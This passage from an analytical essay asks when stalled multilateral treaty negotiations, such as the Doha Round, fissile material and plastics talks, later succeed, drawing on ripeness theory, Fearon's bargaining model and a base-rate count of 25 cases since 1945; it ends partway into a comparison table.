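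Ministers tried again in Geneva from 21 to 29 July 2008, but the talks broke down over a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs temporarily when imports surged. The United States wanted to let these countries exceed existing tariff limits only when imports had reached at least 140 percent of their usual level. India refused, with the backing of about 100 developing countries, according to Khor's report from the meeting (*Trade*, 2008).

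Observers disagree about how close the ministers came to a deal. Pascal Lamy, the head of the WTO, said that they had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and had missed a package that would have saved $130 billion a year in tariffs, according to UN News' *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban* (2008). If he was right, a bargaining range probably existed and the parties missed it.

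Blustein interviewed leading participants, obtained their notes of the main sessions, and reached a different conclusion. American farm and industry groups and leading members of Congress were deeply unhappy with Lamy's compromise, and the United States backed away after first supporting it. India's opposition was stronger than earlier reports had suggested. In *The WTO's Mini-Ministerial of July 2008* (2008), the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, lists the safeguard as only one of many unresolved issues. The South Centre suspects that the real obstacle was cotton, because the United States could not cut its subsidies to cotton growers.

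Blustein's account is more persuasive. Provisional agreement on 18 topics binds nobody until negotiators settle the whole package, and they tend to leave the hardest topics until last. If a technical point about tariffs had been the only obstacle, someone would probably have resolved it in the following 18 years.

Parízek argues instead that a deal may exist but governments cannot communicate well enough to find it. A country that cares mainly about agriculture can say so in public, and others will believe it because its leaders would be punished at home for retreating. A rich country with many export industries cannot easily do the same, because naming its priorities would reveal that it was ready to sacrifice the other industries. Parízek coded statements by ministers from the 47 largest exporters at eight WTO conferences between 1996 and 2011 and found considerable support for this pattern.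 The finding helps explain why the talks were slow, but it does not show that any package would have satisfied both the American Congress and Indian farmers.

The round has since neither succeeded nor formally ended. In Bali in 2013, members adopted a small package of the least contentious items, mainly an agreement on trade facilitation, one of the subjects over which the Cancún meeting had collapsed. In Nairobi in 2015, ministers recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and others did not (Fefer, US Congressional Research Service). The South Centre (2016) argues that the mandates legally continue because no WTO body has decided to end them.

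The most recent ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé in March 2026, closed without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The United States and Brazil clashed over farm subsidies and market access, much as governments had in 2003 and 2008.

### Saving part of a stalled agreement

People who are more hopeful about Doha reply that governments can still agree on parts of a stalled package. Their best example is the talks on fisheries subsidies, which were part of the 2001 mandate. These subsidies help fleets catch more fish than the sea can replace. WTO members adopted an agreement in June 2022, and it entered into force in September 2025. By May 2026, 119 members had accepted it, according to the WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting* (2026).

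The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them, and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. It leaves out wider limits on subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, such as help with building boats or buying fuel. Members promised in Yaoundé to keep working on those limits, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

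The remaining talks face familiar opponents. The United States and India indicated in 2025 that they would not approve the draft of the second part, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2025). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that India considers the draft unfair to developing countries and wants them to have 25 years to adjust, with stricter limits on large industrial fleets that fish far from home. As of July 2025, India had not ratified the first part either, according to Third World Network.

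The first part is an achievement, and writing off everything in the Doha mandate would have been a mistake. But the agreement took 21 years and covers the subsidies that governments find hardest to defend. Under Article 12, it lapses four years after its entry into force unless members adopt the wider rules they left out or decide to keep the agreement.

Settling the easier subjects separately can also make the rest harder to settle. The single undertaking was meant to let governments accept a loss on one subject in exchange for a gain on another. Once they have settled customs procedures and illegal fishing, they have less to offer in return for cuts to farm subsidies. Brazil seems to have seen this problem in Yaoundé, where it tied progress on digital trade, which the United States wanted, to movement on agriculture, but the conference agreed on neither.

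### Forums that outlast the prospect of agreement

Both the WTO and the Conference on Disarmament have kept meeting through their deadlocks. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov suggests that some forums survive because they allow governments to appear active without committing themselves to anything. Continued meetings therefore do not necessarily show that governments still expect a deal.

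Dimitrov's example is forests. Many developed countries wanted a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia and other developing countries resisted, regarding forests as a national resource. The governments settled for a statement of principles whose title begins "Non-legally binding". They set up a panel on forests in 1995 and the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, according to REDD-Monitor's *The Glasgow Declaration on forests is far from unprecedented* (2021).

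*Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005) describes the forum as "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". Governments created it after repeatedly failing to agree on a policy, when they could have stopped talking. Dimitrov attributes this partly to a norm that countries should deal with environmental problems together. Abandoning the talks would openly break that norm, while attending a forum without powers respects it and requires little of governments.

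The forum's later history fits this account fairly well. At its 21st session, in May 2026, its secretariat reported that progress was too slow to meet the world's forest goals by 2030, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). Voluntary contributions have fallen steeply. IISD's *UN Forum Prepares for 2030 Review of International Arrangement on Forests* reports one participant's suggestion that donors see the forum as "a talk shop". Delegates said privately that forests were a low priority for the contributing countries.

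Motives are hard to prove, however. Some governments may have accepted a weak forum because they hoped to strengthen it later, and regular meetings can keep experts in contact until conditions improve. The forum's powers are easier to judge. When governments create a body that cannot negotiate binding rules, its continued existence is very weak evidence of whether a treaty is likely.

### Whether anyone can recognize a deadlock in advance

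Explaining deadlocks by conflicting interests can easily become circular. An observer may conclude that there was no bargaining range when talks fail, then decide that a range existed after all, or that interests changed, if they later succeed. No outcome could then count against the explanation, so it would be useless for forecasting.

*Gridlock* said in May 2013 that deeper gridlock appeared likely and that climate change was arguably the clearest case. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement less than three years later. A defender could fairly say that Paris succeeded only because it left out binding emissions targets, so the deal that *Gridlock* considered blocked never arrived. But nobody in 2013 could have used that point to tell whether governments would sign a major climate agreement. *Gridlock* also allowed that institutions might adapt.

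Their four causes are general trends that affect almost all negotiations at once, so they cannot show which stalled talks will recover. The high seas talks involved many states, a complicated subject and several overlapping organizations, yet they recovered within months. The trends imply that recoveries should have become rarer over the decades, and a count of cases can test that.

Observers who looked closely at one negotiation have sometimes made better predictions. A few months after the July 2008 breakdown, Blustein wrote that the prospects for completing the Doha Round in its existing form were very poor, while the G20 leaders were calling for talks to resume quickly. The fissile material talks are a more mixed case. An observer in 1995 could have read about the dispute over stocks in Shannon's report and correctly predicted a deadlock, but other disputes held up the talks for much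 of the next 14 years. An observer in May 2009, when a programme of work had just been adopted, would have had good reason to expect negotiations within weeks.

A forecaster can avoid the circularity by identifying a blocking state during the stall and asking what it would need to accept a deal. If meeting that demand would drive away another necessary government, there is probably no deal that all of them would accept. This appears to be true of Pakistan's demand on fissile material stocks and of the American and Indian positions on agriculture in 2008. It was not true of the climate talks in early 2010, since the largest emitters had already accepted the Copenhagen Accord.

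## The view that a stall alone says little

A third view is that stalled talks can later succeed or fail, depending on observable conditions. The main candidates are how much the stall hurts and how long governments expect an agreement to last. Wolfe (2010), writing nine years into the Doha Round, did not think the round's problems showed that the trading system was weak.

### Stalemates that hurt both sides

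*Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) presents the best-known theory of timing in negotiations, developed mainly for wars. In this theory, a conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides believe that they are in a painful stalemate, that neither can escape it by escalating, and that a negotiated way out exists. They don't need a particular solution in mind, but each must think the other is also willing to look for one.

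The civil war in El Salvador is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and fought their way into the capital, but the popular uprising they had hoped for did not happen. The government's supporters learned that the army could neither protect them nor defeat the rebels. The United Nations mediator, Alvaro de Soto, later said that serious negotiation became possible at this point. Expected pain can also lead parties to negotiate. In South Africa, the two sides negotiated between 1990 and 1994 more because they feared a catastrophe than because of the casualties they had already suffered.

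The theory covers only the decision to start negotiating, which governments in a stalled multilateral negotiation have usually already made. Zartman argues that to finish, the parties also need an outcome attractive enough to pull them towards agreement, though he admits that researchers know less about this.

Zartman calls ripeness necessary but not sufficient, so his theory is most useful for identifying talks that are unlikely to progress. The stall in Geneva does little harm to any state that could end it. Pakistan can keep making fissile material while the talks are stuck, and the five established nuclear powers already have large stocks. Much the same is true of the Doha talks, where the main trading powers have signed hundreds of smaller deals instead.

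Unfortunately, a tolerable stall may therefore have to get worse before it ends. Zartman acknowledges this and calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship".

### Whether anyone can see ripeness in advance

Critics say the theory is circular, because people recognize a ripe moment only after talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for the signs without knowing the outcome. They can check whether leaders say the conflict has become unbearable and the other side seems ready to negotiate, and compare these statements with figures on casualties and spending.

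This reply works in principle, but the theory depends on what the parties perceive. If leaders do not feel trapped, the conflict is not ripe, however strong the evidence that they should. So when a damaging stalemate continues, a defender of the theory can always say that the leaders do not feel trapped yet. Zartman accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive.

Experienced diplomats have disagreed about particular cases. US Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991 and reported that the parties would not negotiate seriously over Yugoslavia's future until they felt more urgency and danger. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading". Holbrooke had the advantage of hindsight, and critics argue that such judgments depend on it.

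Pain can also make a party more stubborn. During the crisis of 1979–81 over American hostages in Tehran, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders saw it as a reason to resist. Growing pain could therefore mean either that a stall is about to end or that it is becoming harder to break. O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, examined the theory through the Northern Ireland peace process and concluded that its claims to predictive power were unsustainable, partly because the information needed to apply it is so subjective.

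Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, tries to repair the theory by measuring each side's readiness separately and as a matter of degree. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on international development, a party's readiness depends on how much it wants the conflict to end and how optimistic it is about negotiating. The conflict becomes riper as the coalition of ready people on both sides grows. This version is more useful to forecasters because they can revise an estimate of readiness as evidence comes in. But they still have to judge motives from outside, which is harder than estimating what a blocking state loses with each year of delay.

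### Why governments hold out

In a 1998 article, Fearon models mathematically how governments hold out for better terms. Two governments first bargain over two possible agreements, and each prefers a different one. Neither benefits from cooperation until one concedes. They then adopt the agreement the other government prefers, and each decides whether to comply or cheat.

Suppose a government's payoff is 6 a year under the agreement it prefers, 4 a year under the one the other side prefers, and -1 a year with no agreement. If it cheats, it gets 12 a year until the other side notices. Cooperation then ends for good, and both sides go back to -1 a year.

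The government with the worse deal has the most reason to cheat. Let r be its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future benefits, and D the number of years before the other side would notice. It complies as long as

4 ≥ 12(1 − e^(−rD)) − e^(−rD),

which works out as D ≤ 0.49/r. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the agreement holds if the other side would detect cheating within 4.9 years. At 2 percent, it holds even if detection takes 24 years. Governments that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, because they have more to lose when it breaks down.

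They are also harder to bring to one. A government that holds out for another year gives up the 4 it could have had by conceding and loses 1 from having no agreement, so waiting costs it 5. If the other side concedes first, it gains an extra 2 a year for good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that stream is worth 2/0.10 = 20 today. Waiting is worth its cost only if the other side concedes at a yearly rate of at least 5/20, or 25 percent. The general formula for this example is

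rate of conceding = r(4 + 1)/(6 − 4).

When a delay occurs in Fearon's model, each side concedes at this rate. If one side were more likely to concede, the other would do better to keep waiting, and if it were less likely, the other would do better to concede at once. Neither knows when the other will concede. Since either side can end the stall, the two 25 percent rates add up to 50 percent a year, and the expected delay is two years.

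At a discount rate of 2 percent, the extra 2 a year is worth 100 today. Each side then concedes at a rate of only 5 percent a year, so the expected delay is ten years.

| Discount rate | Slowest detection at which the agreement holds | Rate at which each side concedes | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 years | 25% a year | 2 years |
| 5% | 9.7 years | 12.5% a year | 4 years |
| 2% | 24 years | 5% a year | 10 years |

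Each side is indifferent between waiting and conceding immediately, so on average neither gains anything by holding out. Together they lose as much from the delay as the whole sum they are fighting over. Neither can avoid this on its own except by giving the other side what it wants.

### How far the model applies

The model shows that patient governments can stall for a long time, but it also has solutions in which one side concedes at once. It allows only two agreements, whereas real governments could often compromise and take 5 each. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can propose any deal. In such models, they usually settle immediately if each knows how much waiting would hurt the other. If they don't know, holding out may be the only convincing way for a government to show that it can wait.

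Fearon solves one version in which each government knows how much it loses from delay but not how much the other loses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a government that loses twice the yearly sum in dispute gives in at once. One that loses 1.5 times that sum holds out for up to four years, and one that loses 1.1 times that sum holds out for up to 17. Modest differences in these losses can therefore separate a short stall from a very long one, and outsiders would struggle to measure them.

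In multilateral talks, a government that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act of 1986 stalled, France and Germany threatened to create their own free trade area. Fearon notes that such a threat works like a higher discount rate and discourages long standoffs. It has little force against a state that the agreement needs in order to work.

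The model is hard to test because nobody can observe a leader's discount rate. Fearon uses the expected life of the agreement as a rough substitute. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades, and any settlement would probably be permanent. Governments usually agree quickly on joint intervention in currency markets, which matters only for a short time. This contrast fits the model, but people also feel more strongly about territory than about exchange rates, which could explain the difference just as well.

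Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* avoids the measurement problem by setting the horizon in a laboratory. Pairs of people played for money, repeatedly dividing a resource while one player's bargaining strength changed. Costly breakdowns were more common when the players were more likely to meet again. But the reason differed from the one in the 1998 model. Players who were about to become weaker fought early because their opponents could not promise to be generous later. The experiment supports the general idea that a long horizon can impede agreement, but it doesn't test whether governments hold out in the way Fearon describes.

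Records of what officials thought at the time are sometimes more direct evidence. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was waiting for the Soviet side to give in. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials in this period preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Scholars with access to the memos disagree about whether a deal was possible, so observers at the time had little chance of knowing.

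### What the length of a stall adds

A simple formula shows how much a long stall should lower the chance that a deal is possible. Suppose an observer starts by giving a probability p that a bargaining range exists. If it does, the parties reach agreement at a yearly rate h, and the chance that they are still stalled after t years is e^(−ht). If there is no range, they are certain to be still stalled. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the chance that a deal is possible after t years without one is

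P = p·e^(−ht) / (p·e^(−ht) + 1 − p).

If p = 0.7 and h = 0.25, the exponential term after two years is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The numerator is then 0.7 × 0.61 = 0.42, and the result is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.30), or 59 percent. After ten years, the result is 16 percent.

The chance of agreement in the coming year falls too, from 15 percent at the start to 13 percent after two years and about 4 percent after ten. It falls even though the rate h never changes, so old stalls could rarely end even if positions don't harden with time.

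The result depends heavily on h, so the table below keeps p at 0.7 and compares three rates. The highest and lowest are the combined rates from the war of attrition above, with discount rates of 10 and 2 percent respectively.

| Yearly rate of agreement if a deal is possible | Chance that a deal is possible after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 16% | 2% |
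| 25% | 59% | 40% | 16% |
| 10% | 66% | 59% | 46% |

If governments that can agree usually do so within a couple of years, a ten-year stall is almost conclusive evidence that the parties can't. They may still agree, however, if they are patient and expect the agreement to last for generations. An observer who expects talks on a permanent settlement to move as fast as talks on a temporary one will give up on them too early. Delays in past cases can help observers estimate how quickly governments that can agree will do so.

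### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that a bargaining range either exists from the start or never will. In practice, new technology, a crisis or a change of leader can create one. Suppose impossible talks become possible at a rate of 5 percent a year. With the original figures, the chance that a deal is possible after a ten-year stall would be 35 percent instead of 16, and it would never fall below 20 percent however long the stall lasted. A range can also disappear, which would lower these figures.

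It also assumes a constant rate of agreement, but negotiators often save their concessions for a deadline. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority was due to expire. An observer should learn little from silence in the months before such a deadline, but much more if it passes without agreement. The rate may also fall as the stall goes on. In Fearon's version with hidden costs, the governments hurt most by delay give in first, so with a discount rate of 10 percent the combined rate falls from 40 percent a year towards 20 percent. A later year without agreement is then weaker evidence than an early one.

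A third assumption is that the parties are trying. Formal negotiations on fissile material never began, so the lack of a treaty after 31 years doesn't show that bargaining failed. This is no reason for optimism, because, as Fearon points out, governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect any agreement to be unenforceable. Their refusal to begin may be better evidence of a treaty's prospects than the length of the delay.

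Finally, p is a guess. An observer who began at 90 percent instead of 70 would still be at 42 percent after ten years, with h at 0.25. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether to continue after the same long stall. Learning more about the parties would do more to settle their disagreement than waiting another year. Fraga (2016) compared the failed 2003 trade conference in Cancún with a more successful one in Hong Kong in 2005 and found that governments changed their negotiating strategies when their outside options changed, and that the new strategies helped to overcome the deadlock.

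### The Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that preceded Doha, shows how a change outside the negotiations can matter more than the time elapsed. Ministers launched the round in September 1986 and gave themselves four years to finish. It covered almost every subject in world trade, including services, patents and farm subsidies. According to the WTO's *Uruguay Round*, a ministerial conference had stalled over agriculture in 1982, and a mid-term meeting in Montreal did too in December 1988, though officials resolved that dispute by the following April.

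The concluding session opened in Brussels in December 1990 and failed over agriculture again. The United States wanted deep cuts in farm support, and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, would not agree to cuts that deep. Fearon sees this as a war of attrition.

The existing policies were expensive. Paarlberg (1997), in *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round*, cites estimates that the European Community's farm support cost its consumers and taxpayers about $48 billion in 1986–87 and gave farmers benefits worth $33 billion. The real budget cost of American farm programmes rose roughly fivefold between 1980 and 1986. Both sides had therefore been paying heavily for years when they failed to agree in Brussels, so a forecaster who looked only for a painful stalemate would have expected agreement too soon.

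In February 1991, two months after Brussels, the European Commission proposed a radical reform of farm policy. The agriculture ministers adopted a weaker version at a meeting of 18–21 May 1992, according to CVCE's *The reform of the CAP*. The reform cut guaranteed cereal prices by 29 percent over three years and required larger farmers to leave 15 percent of their arable land idle. The price cut made it easier for the European Community to accept limits on export subsidies, which cover the gap between a high European price and a lower world price. In November 1992 the Community settled most of its farm dispute with the United States in the Blair House accord. Governments concluded the round on 15 December 1993, three years after the Brussels failure.

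Scholars disagree about why Europe changed its policy. Paarlberg argues that the Uruguay Round contributed little, and that the most important outside pressure came from American threats of sanctions in a separate dispute over animal feed. That dispute rested on a European promise from an earlier trade round. Daugbjerg and Swinbank (2008) argue that the reform was largely a response to Europe's partners in the Uruguay Round. *Why did the 1992 reform take place?* (Oxford University Press) gives some support to this view, noting that the German and French leaders, Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand, were keen to conclude the round and that Germany had important interests in its other subjects.

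The timing of the Commission's proposal also supports Daugbjerg and Swinbank's view, but budget costs and the feed dispute were pressing in the same months, so the timing doesn't settle the question. If they are right, it is fair to call Brussels a productive failure, because the stall put pressure on Europe to make the concession that ended it. If Paarlberg is right, the talks benefited from a reform that would mostly have happened anyway, and tying every other subject to agriculture only delayed them.

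A forecaster in the summer of 1992 could see, without knowing who was right, that the European Community had changed the policy that was blocking agreement. A draft from December 1991 was also complete except for each country's commitments on tariffs and services. Yet the formula, with p = 0.7 and h = 0.25, would have lowered the chance that a deal was possible from 70 percent at the time of Brussels to 52 percent by December 1993. The estimate would have fallen with each month that passed without a deal, even though most of the important news in that period was good.

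The WTO says the delay had some merits because it let negotiators go further than they could have in 1990 on some aspects of services and patents, and on the plan to create the WTO itself. The WTO is not a neutral judge of the talks that created it, but its claim is plausible for subjects on which officials kept working during the stall.

John Schmidt, the chief American negotiator in the final year, gives three other reasons for the success in *How We Created the WTO* (2015): economic optimism, unusual harmony between the major powers, and a firm deadline. The deadline was the date when the president would lose the authority to submit a deal to Congress for a simple yes-or-no vote. The economic optimism is doubtful, because Germany and France were in recession in 1993. The deadline clearly made the negotiators focus, but governments had let earlier deadlines of the same kind pass. It probably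 worked this time because the main farm dispute was nearly settled.

Some important changes happened in private. Japan had long banned rice imports, and its refusal to lift the ban threatened the whole farm agreement. Schmidt reveals that Japanese negotiators privately agreed to allow some imports weeks before the talks ended. The two sides then staged "final negotiations" over the last weekend, and television cameras followed the Japanese foreign minister in and out. On 13 December the prime minister announced that these last efforts had failed and that Japan had no choice but to accept limited imports. Until that day, anyone relying on public statements would have thought Japan was still blocking the agreement.

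## How often stalled negotiations were followed by agreement

Governments later reached some agreement on the main question in 15 of 25 stalled negotiations since 1945. Ten of these agreements were full, four were partial, and one did not include the main powers. Eleven of the 15 came within about three years of the stall. Most talks that remained stalled for longer have not produced an agreement.

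### Which talks belong on the list

This count covers negotiations among three or more states that had a formal mandate for a binding instrument and, since 1945, passed a deadline or concluding session without adopting one. Three of 28 well-known candidates don't meet these criteria. One is the forest talks at the 1992 Earth Summit, where governments never had a mandate for a convention. Another is the climate talks that broke down in The Hague in 2000, where governments meant to adopt rules for carrying out the Kyoto Protocol as decisions, not as a new treaty.

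The third is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The parties gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

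The rule also changes how two familiar cases are counted. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are standard examples of treaties that governments made elsewhere after this same consensus forum had failed, but the forum never had a mandate to ban either weapon. In 1995 its members were trying to tighten an existing protocol on mines. They ran out of time that October and adopted the stronger protocol the following May, so the table lists landmines as a quick recovery within the forum. On cluster munitions, the forum refused a mandate in 2006, agreed to negotiate a year later, and failed to adopt a draft protocol in November 2011. The treaty banning these weapons dates from 2008, three years before that failure, so it does not count as a later agreement and the case is classed as a failure.

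Several other choices affect the count:

- The clock starts when the session meant to conclude the talks ends without a text, or at the first missed deadline if there was no such session. It stops when governments adopt a successor.
- Repeated failures on the same treaty count once, from the first.
- The UN Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate only to make proposals. It is on the list because the proposals were for a treaty, and its clock starts in May 1948, when it reported an impasse.
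- The Copenhagen climate talks qualify because one of their two mandates was for new binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

### The 25 cases

The last column of the table records four features of each negotiation at the time of the stall. D means that delegates had a single, nearly complete draft. F means that few states (six at most, counting the European Community or Union as one) were openly blocking agreement. M means that supporters probably had a majority large enough to outvote the objectors, in the same forum or in the UN General Assembly. V means that the agreement needed verification between rivals. "Main powers outside" lists important governments that voted against the successor, abstained, distanced themselves from it or took no part in its adoption. A plus sign marks a period that had not ended by 5 December 2026.

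| Negotiation | Stalled | Successor | Grade | Years | Forum | Main powers outside | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy control | 1948 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partial | 20.1 | New | France, China | F, V |
| Width of territorial waters | 1960 | Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Full | 22.0 | Same | US, Soviet Union, UK | D |
| Nuclear test ban | 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Partial | 1.5 | New | France, China | F, V |
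| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Full | 2.5 | Same | None | F |
| European troop cuts | 1989 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Full | 1.8 | New | None | V |
| Uruguay Round | 1990 | WTO agreements, 1993 | Full | 3.0 | Same | None | F |
| Landmine rules | 1995 | Amended mines protocol, 1996 | Full | 0.6 | Same | None | D, F |
| Fissile material | 1995 | None | Open | 31.2+ | – | – | F, V |
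| OECD investment agreement | 1997 | None | Abandoned | 29.5+ | – | – | – |
| Biosafety | 1999 | Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Full | 0.9 | Same | None | D, F |
| Film and TV performers' rights | 2000 | Beijing Treaty, 2012 | Full | 11.5 | Same | None | D, F |
| Biological weapons inspections | 2001 | None | Open | 25.3+ | – | – | D, F, V |
| Doha Round | 2005 | None | Open | 21.9+ | – | – | – |
| Free Trade Area of the Americas | 2005 | None | Abandoned | 21.9+ | – | – | F |
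| Terrorism convention | 2006 | None | Open | 20.2+ | – | – | D |
| Broadcasters' rights | 2007 | None | Open | 19.5+ | – | – | – |
| Copenhagen climate talks | 2009 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Full | 6.0 | Same | None | F |
| Cluster munitions protocol | 2011 | None | Abandoned | 15.0+ | – | – | D |
| Arms trade | 2012 | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Without main powers | 0.7 | New | Russia, China, India | D, F, M |
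| Fisheries subsidies | 2019 | WTO agreement, 2022 | Partial | 2.5 | Same | None | – |
| High seas | 2022 | High seas treaty, 2023 | Full | 0.8 | Same | Russia | D, M |
| Cybercrime | 2024 | UN convention, 2024 | Full | 0.9 | Same | None | D, M |
| Pandemics | 2024 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Partial | 1.0 | Same | US, Russia | M |
| Plastics | 2024 | None | Open | 2.0+ | – | – | – |
| Shipping emissions | 2025 | None | Open | 1.1+ | – | – | D |

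Some of the grades are debatable. The Law of the Sea Convention counts as full because the powers that withheld their votes objected mainly to its rules on seabed mining, and they have accepted its 12-mile limit on territorial waters. The Paris Agreement counts as full because it covers every country's emissions after the Kyoto period, though anyone who considers binding targets the main issue would call it partial. The Doha Round counts as open despite the 2013 customs agreement because its main dispute was over farm and industrial tariffs.

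The pandemic agreement is partial because it still lacks an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted the agreement without the annex a year later. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. In May 2026 they gave themselves more time, and they now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

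Two of the open cases are recent enough to change soon. One is the plastics treaty, which governments began work on in 2022 and planned to finish in two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The talks adjourned in Busan in 2024, according to PINA's *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year* (2024), and collapsed in Geneva in August 2025. They resume in Nairobi in March 2027. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, but the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose this, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chair's latest paper includes wording that would leave production out. A treaty on those terms would probably count as partial.

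The shipping talks had got further before they stalled. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization approved a draft that would have put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, governments put off the decision for a second time, although most backed the core of the design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Negotiators will work from a new text in April 2027 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

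### The base rate

Fifteen of the 25 cases were successes, a rate of 60 percent. With so few cases, it is safer to use (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a small sample can't produce a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. This lowers the rate for the whole list only slightly, to 59 percent, but matters more for subgroups of four or five cases.

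| What counts as success | Successes | Base rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successor agreement | 15 of 25 | 16/27 = 59% | 41% to 77% |
| Full agreement only | 10 of 25 | 11/27 = 41% | 23% to 59% |

The intervals assume that the cases are independent and that each had the same chance of success. Neither assumption is quite true, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Including the five near misses barely changes the result. Governments adopted the Kyoto rules within a year, and bans on landmines and cluster munitions within about two years of failing to agree on them in the consensus forum. They have not agreed on a forest convention or a treaty on autonomous weapons. Adding these five cases gives 18 successes in 30, and the base rate is still 59 percent.

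The base rate counts open cases as failures, which is premature for the plastics and shipping talks. If both succeeded, the rate for any successor agreement would rise to 67 percent. The other eight cases have gone at least 15 years without agreement, so counting them as failures distorts the rate less.

### How long recovery took

The share of talks settled within a given time can be estimated without guessing how the open cases will end. Six of the 25 cases reached agreement within a year, which left 76 percent still stalled. The shipping talks are excluded from the calculation after that because they have been stalled for only 1.1 years. Of the 18 remaining cases, two reached agreement before the two-year mark. The share still stalled at two years is 0.76 × 16/18 = 68 percent, so the share settled is 32 percent. Repeating this step gives the later figures.

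| What counts as success | Settled within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successor agreement | 32% | 46% | 50% |
| Full agreement only | 20% | 29% | 34% |

Each figure could be off by 16 to 20 percentage points in either direction through chance alone.

This calculation includes abandoned talks up to the present day, not just until governments gave up, because an agreement in another forum would still count as a success. For example, the talks on European troop cuts ended in February 1989, and a different set of talks produced a treaty 21 months later.

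The yearly chance of agreement, or agreements divided by years spent stalled, falls steeply as a stall goes on.

| Time since the stall | Agreements | Years spent stalled | Yearly chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 years | 8 | 41 | 19% |
| 2 to 10 years | 4 | 94 | 4% |
| After 10 years | 3 | 128 | 2% |

A newly stalled negotiation thus has very different prospects from one that has been stalled for years. Eleven negotiations on the list were still stalled after ten years. Three of them eventually led to an agreement, and two of these took more than 20 years.

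We would expect this pattern if only some stalled talks have a possible deal, but the decline is faster and comes sooner than in the earlier example. One likely reason is that many recent stalls were only missed deadlines, which delegates made up for at the next session. Applying the 19 percent figure to a real breakdown would therefore be too optimistic.

The length of a delay also depends on when the count starts. The troop talks had gone on without result since 1973, but they had no deadline, so the table shows a delay of 1.8 years for a dispute that had lasted more than 15 years.

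### Whether recoveries have become rarer

If *Gridlock* is right that agreement has become harder, stalled talks should recover less often than they used to. Six of the ten talks that stalled before 2000 led to an agreement within five years. None of the eight that stalled between 2000 and 2011 did, though two recovered later. When *Gridlock* appeared in 2013, this evidence would have looked very strong.

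However, five of the seven talks that have stalled since 2012 led to an agreement within three years. So the record shows a bad decade more than a steady decline. Trade talks account for part of that decade's poor results, since the Doha Round and the Free Trade Area of the Americas missed their deadlines on the same day, partly because of disputes over the same American farm subsidies.

The recent improvement may partly reflect how much easier recent delays are to find. A missed deadline from 2022 or 2024 is easy to find in the news, while a similar delay in the 1970s may be recorded only in archives. The count of recent agreements also overstates what was achieved, since two of the five are partial and one does not include the main powers. The Kyoto rules would have been an exception to the bad decade, but they did not meet the inclusion rule. The list seems to give no good reason to think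 stalled talks now recover less often than they did before 2000.

### What distinguished the talks that recovered

The next table compares negotiations that had each of the four features with those that did not.

| Feature at the time of the stall | Any agreement, with the feature | Without it | Agreement within a year, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
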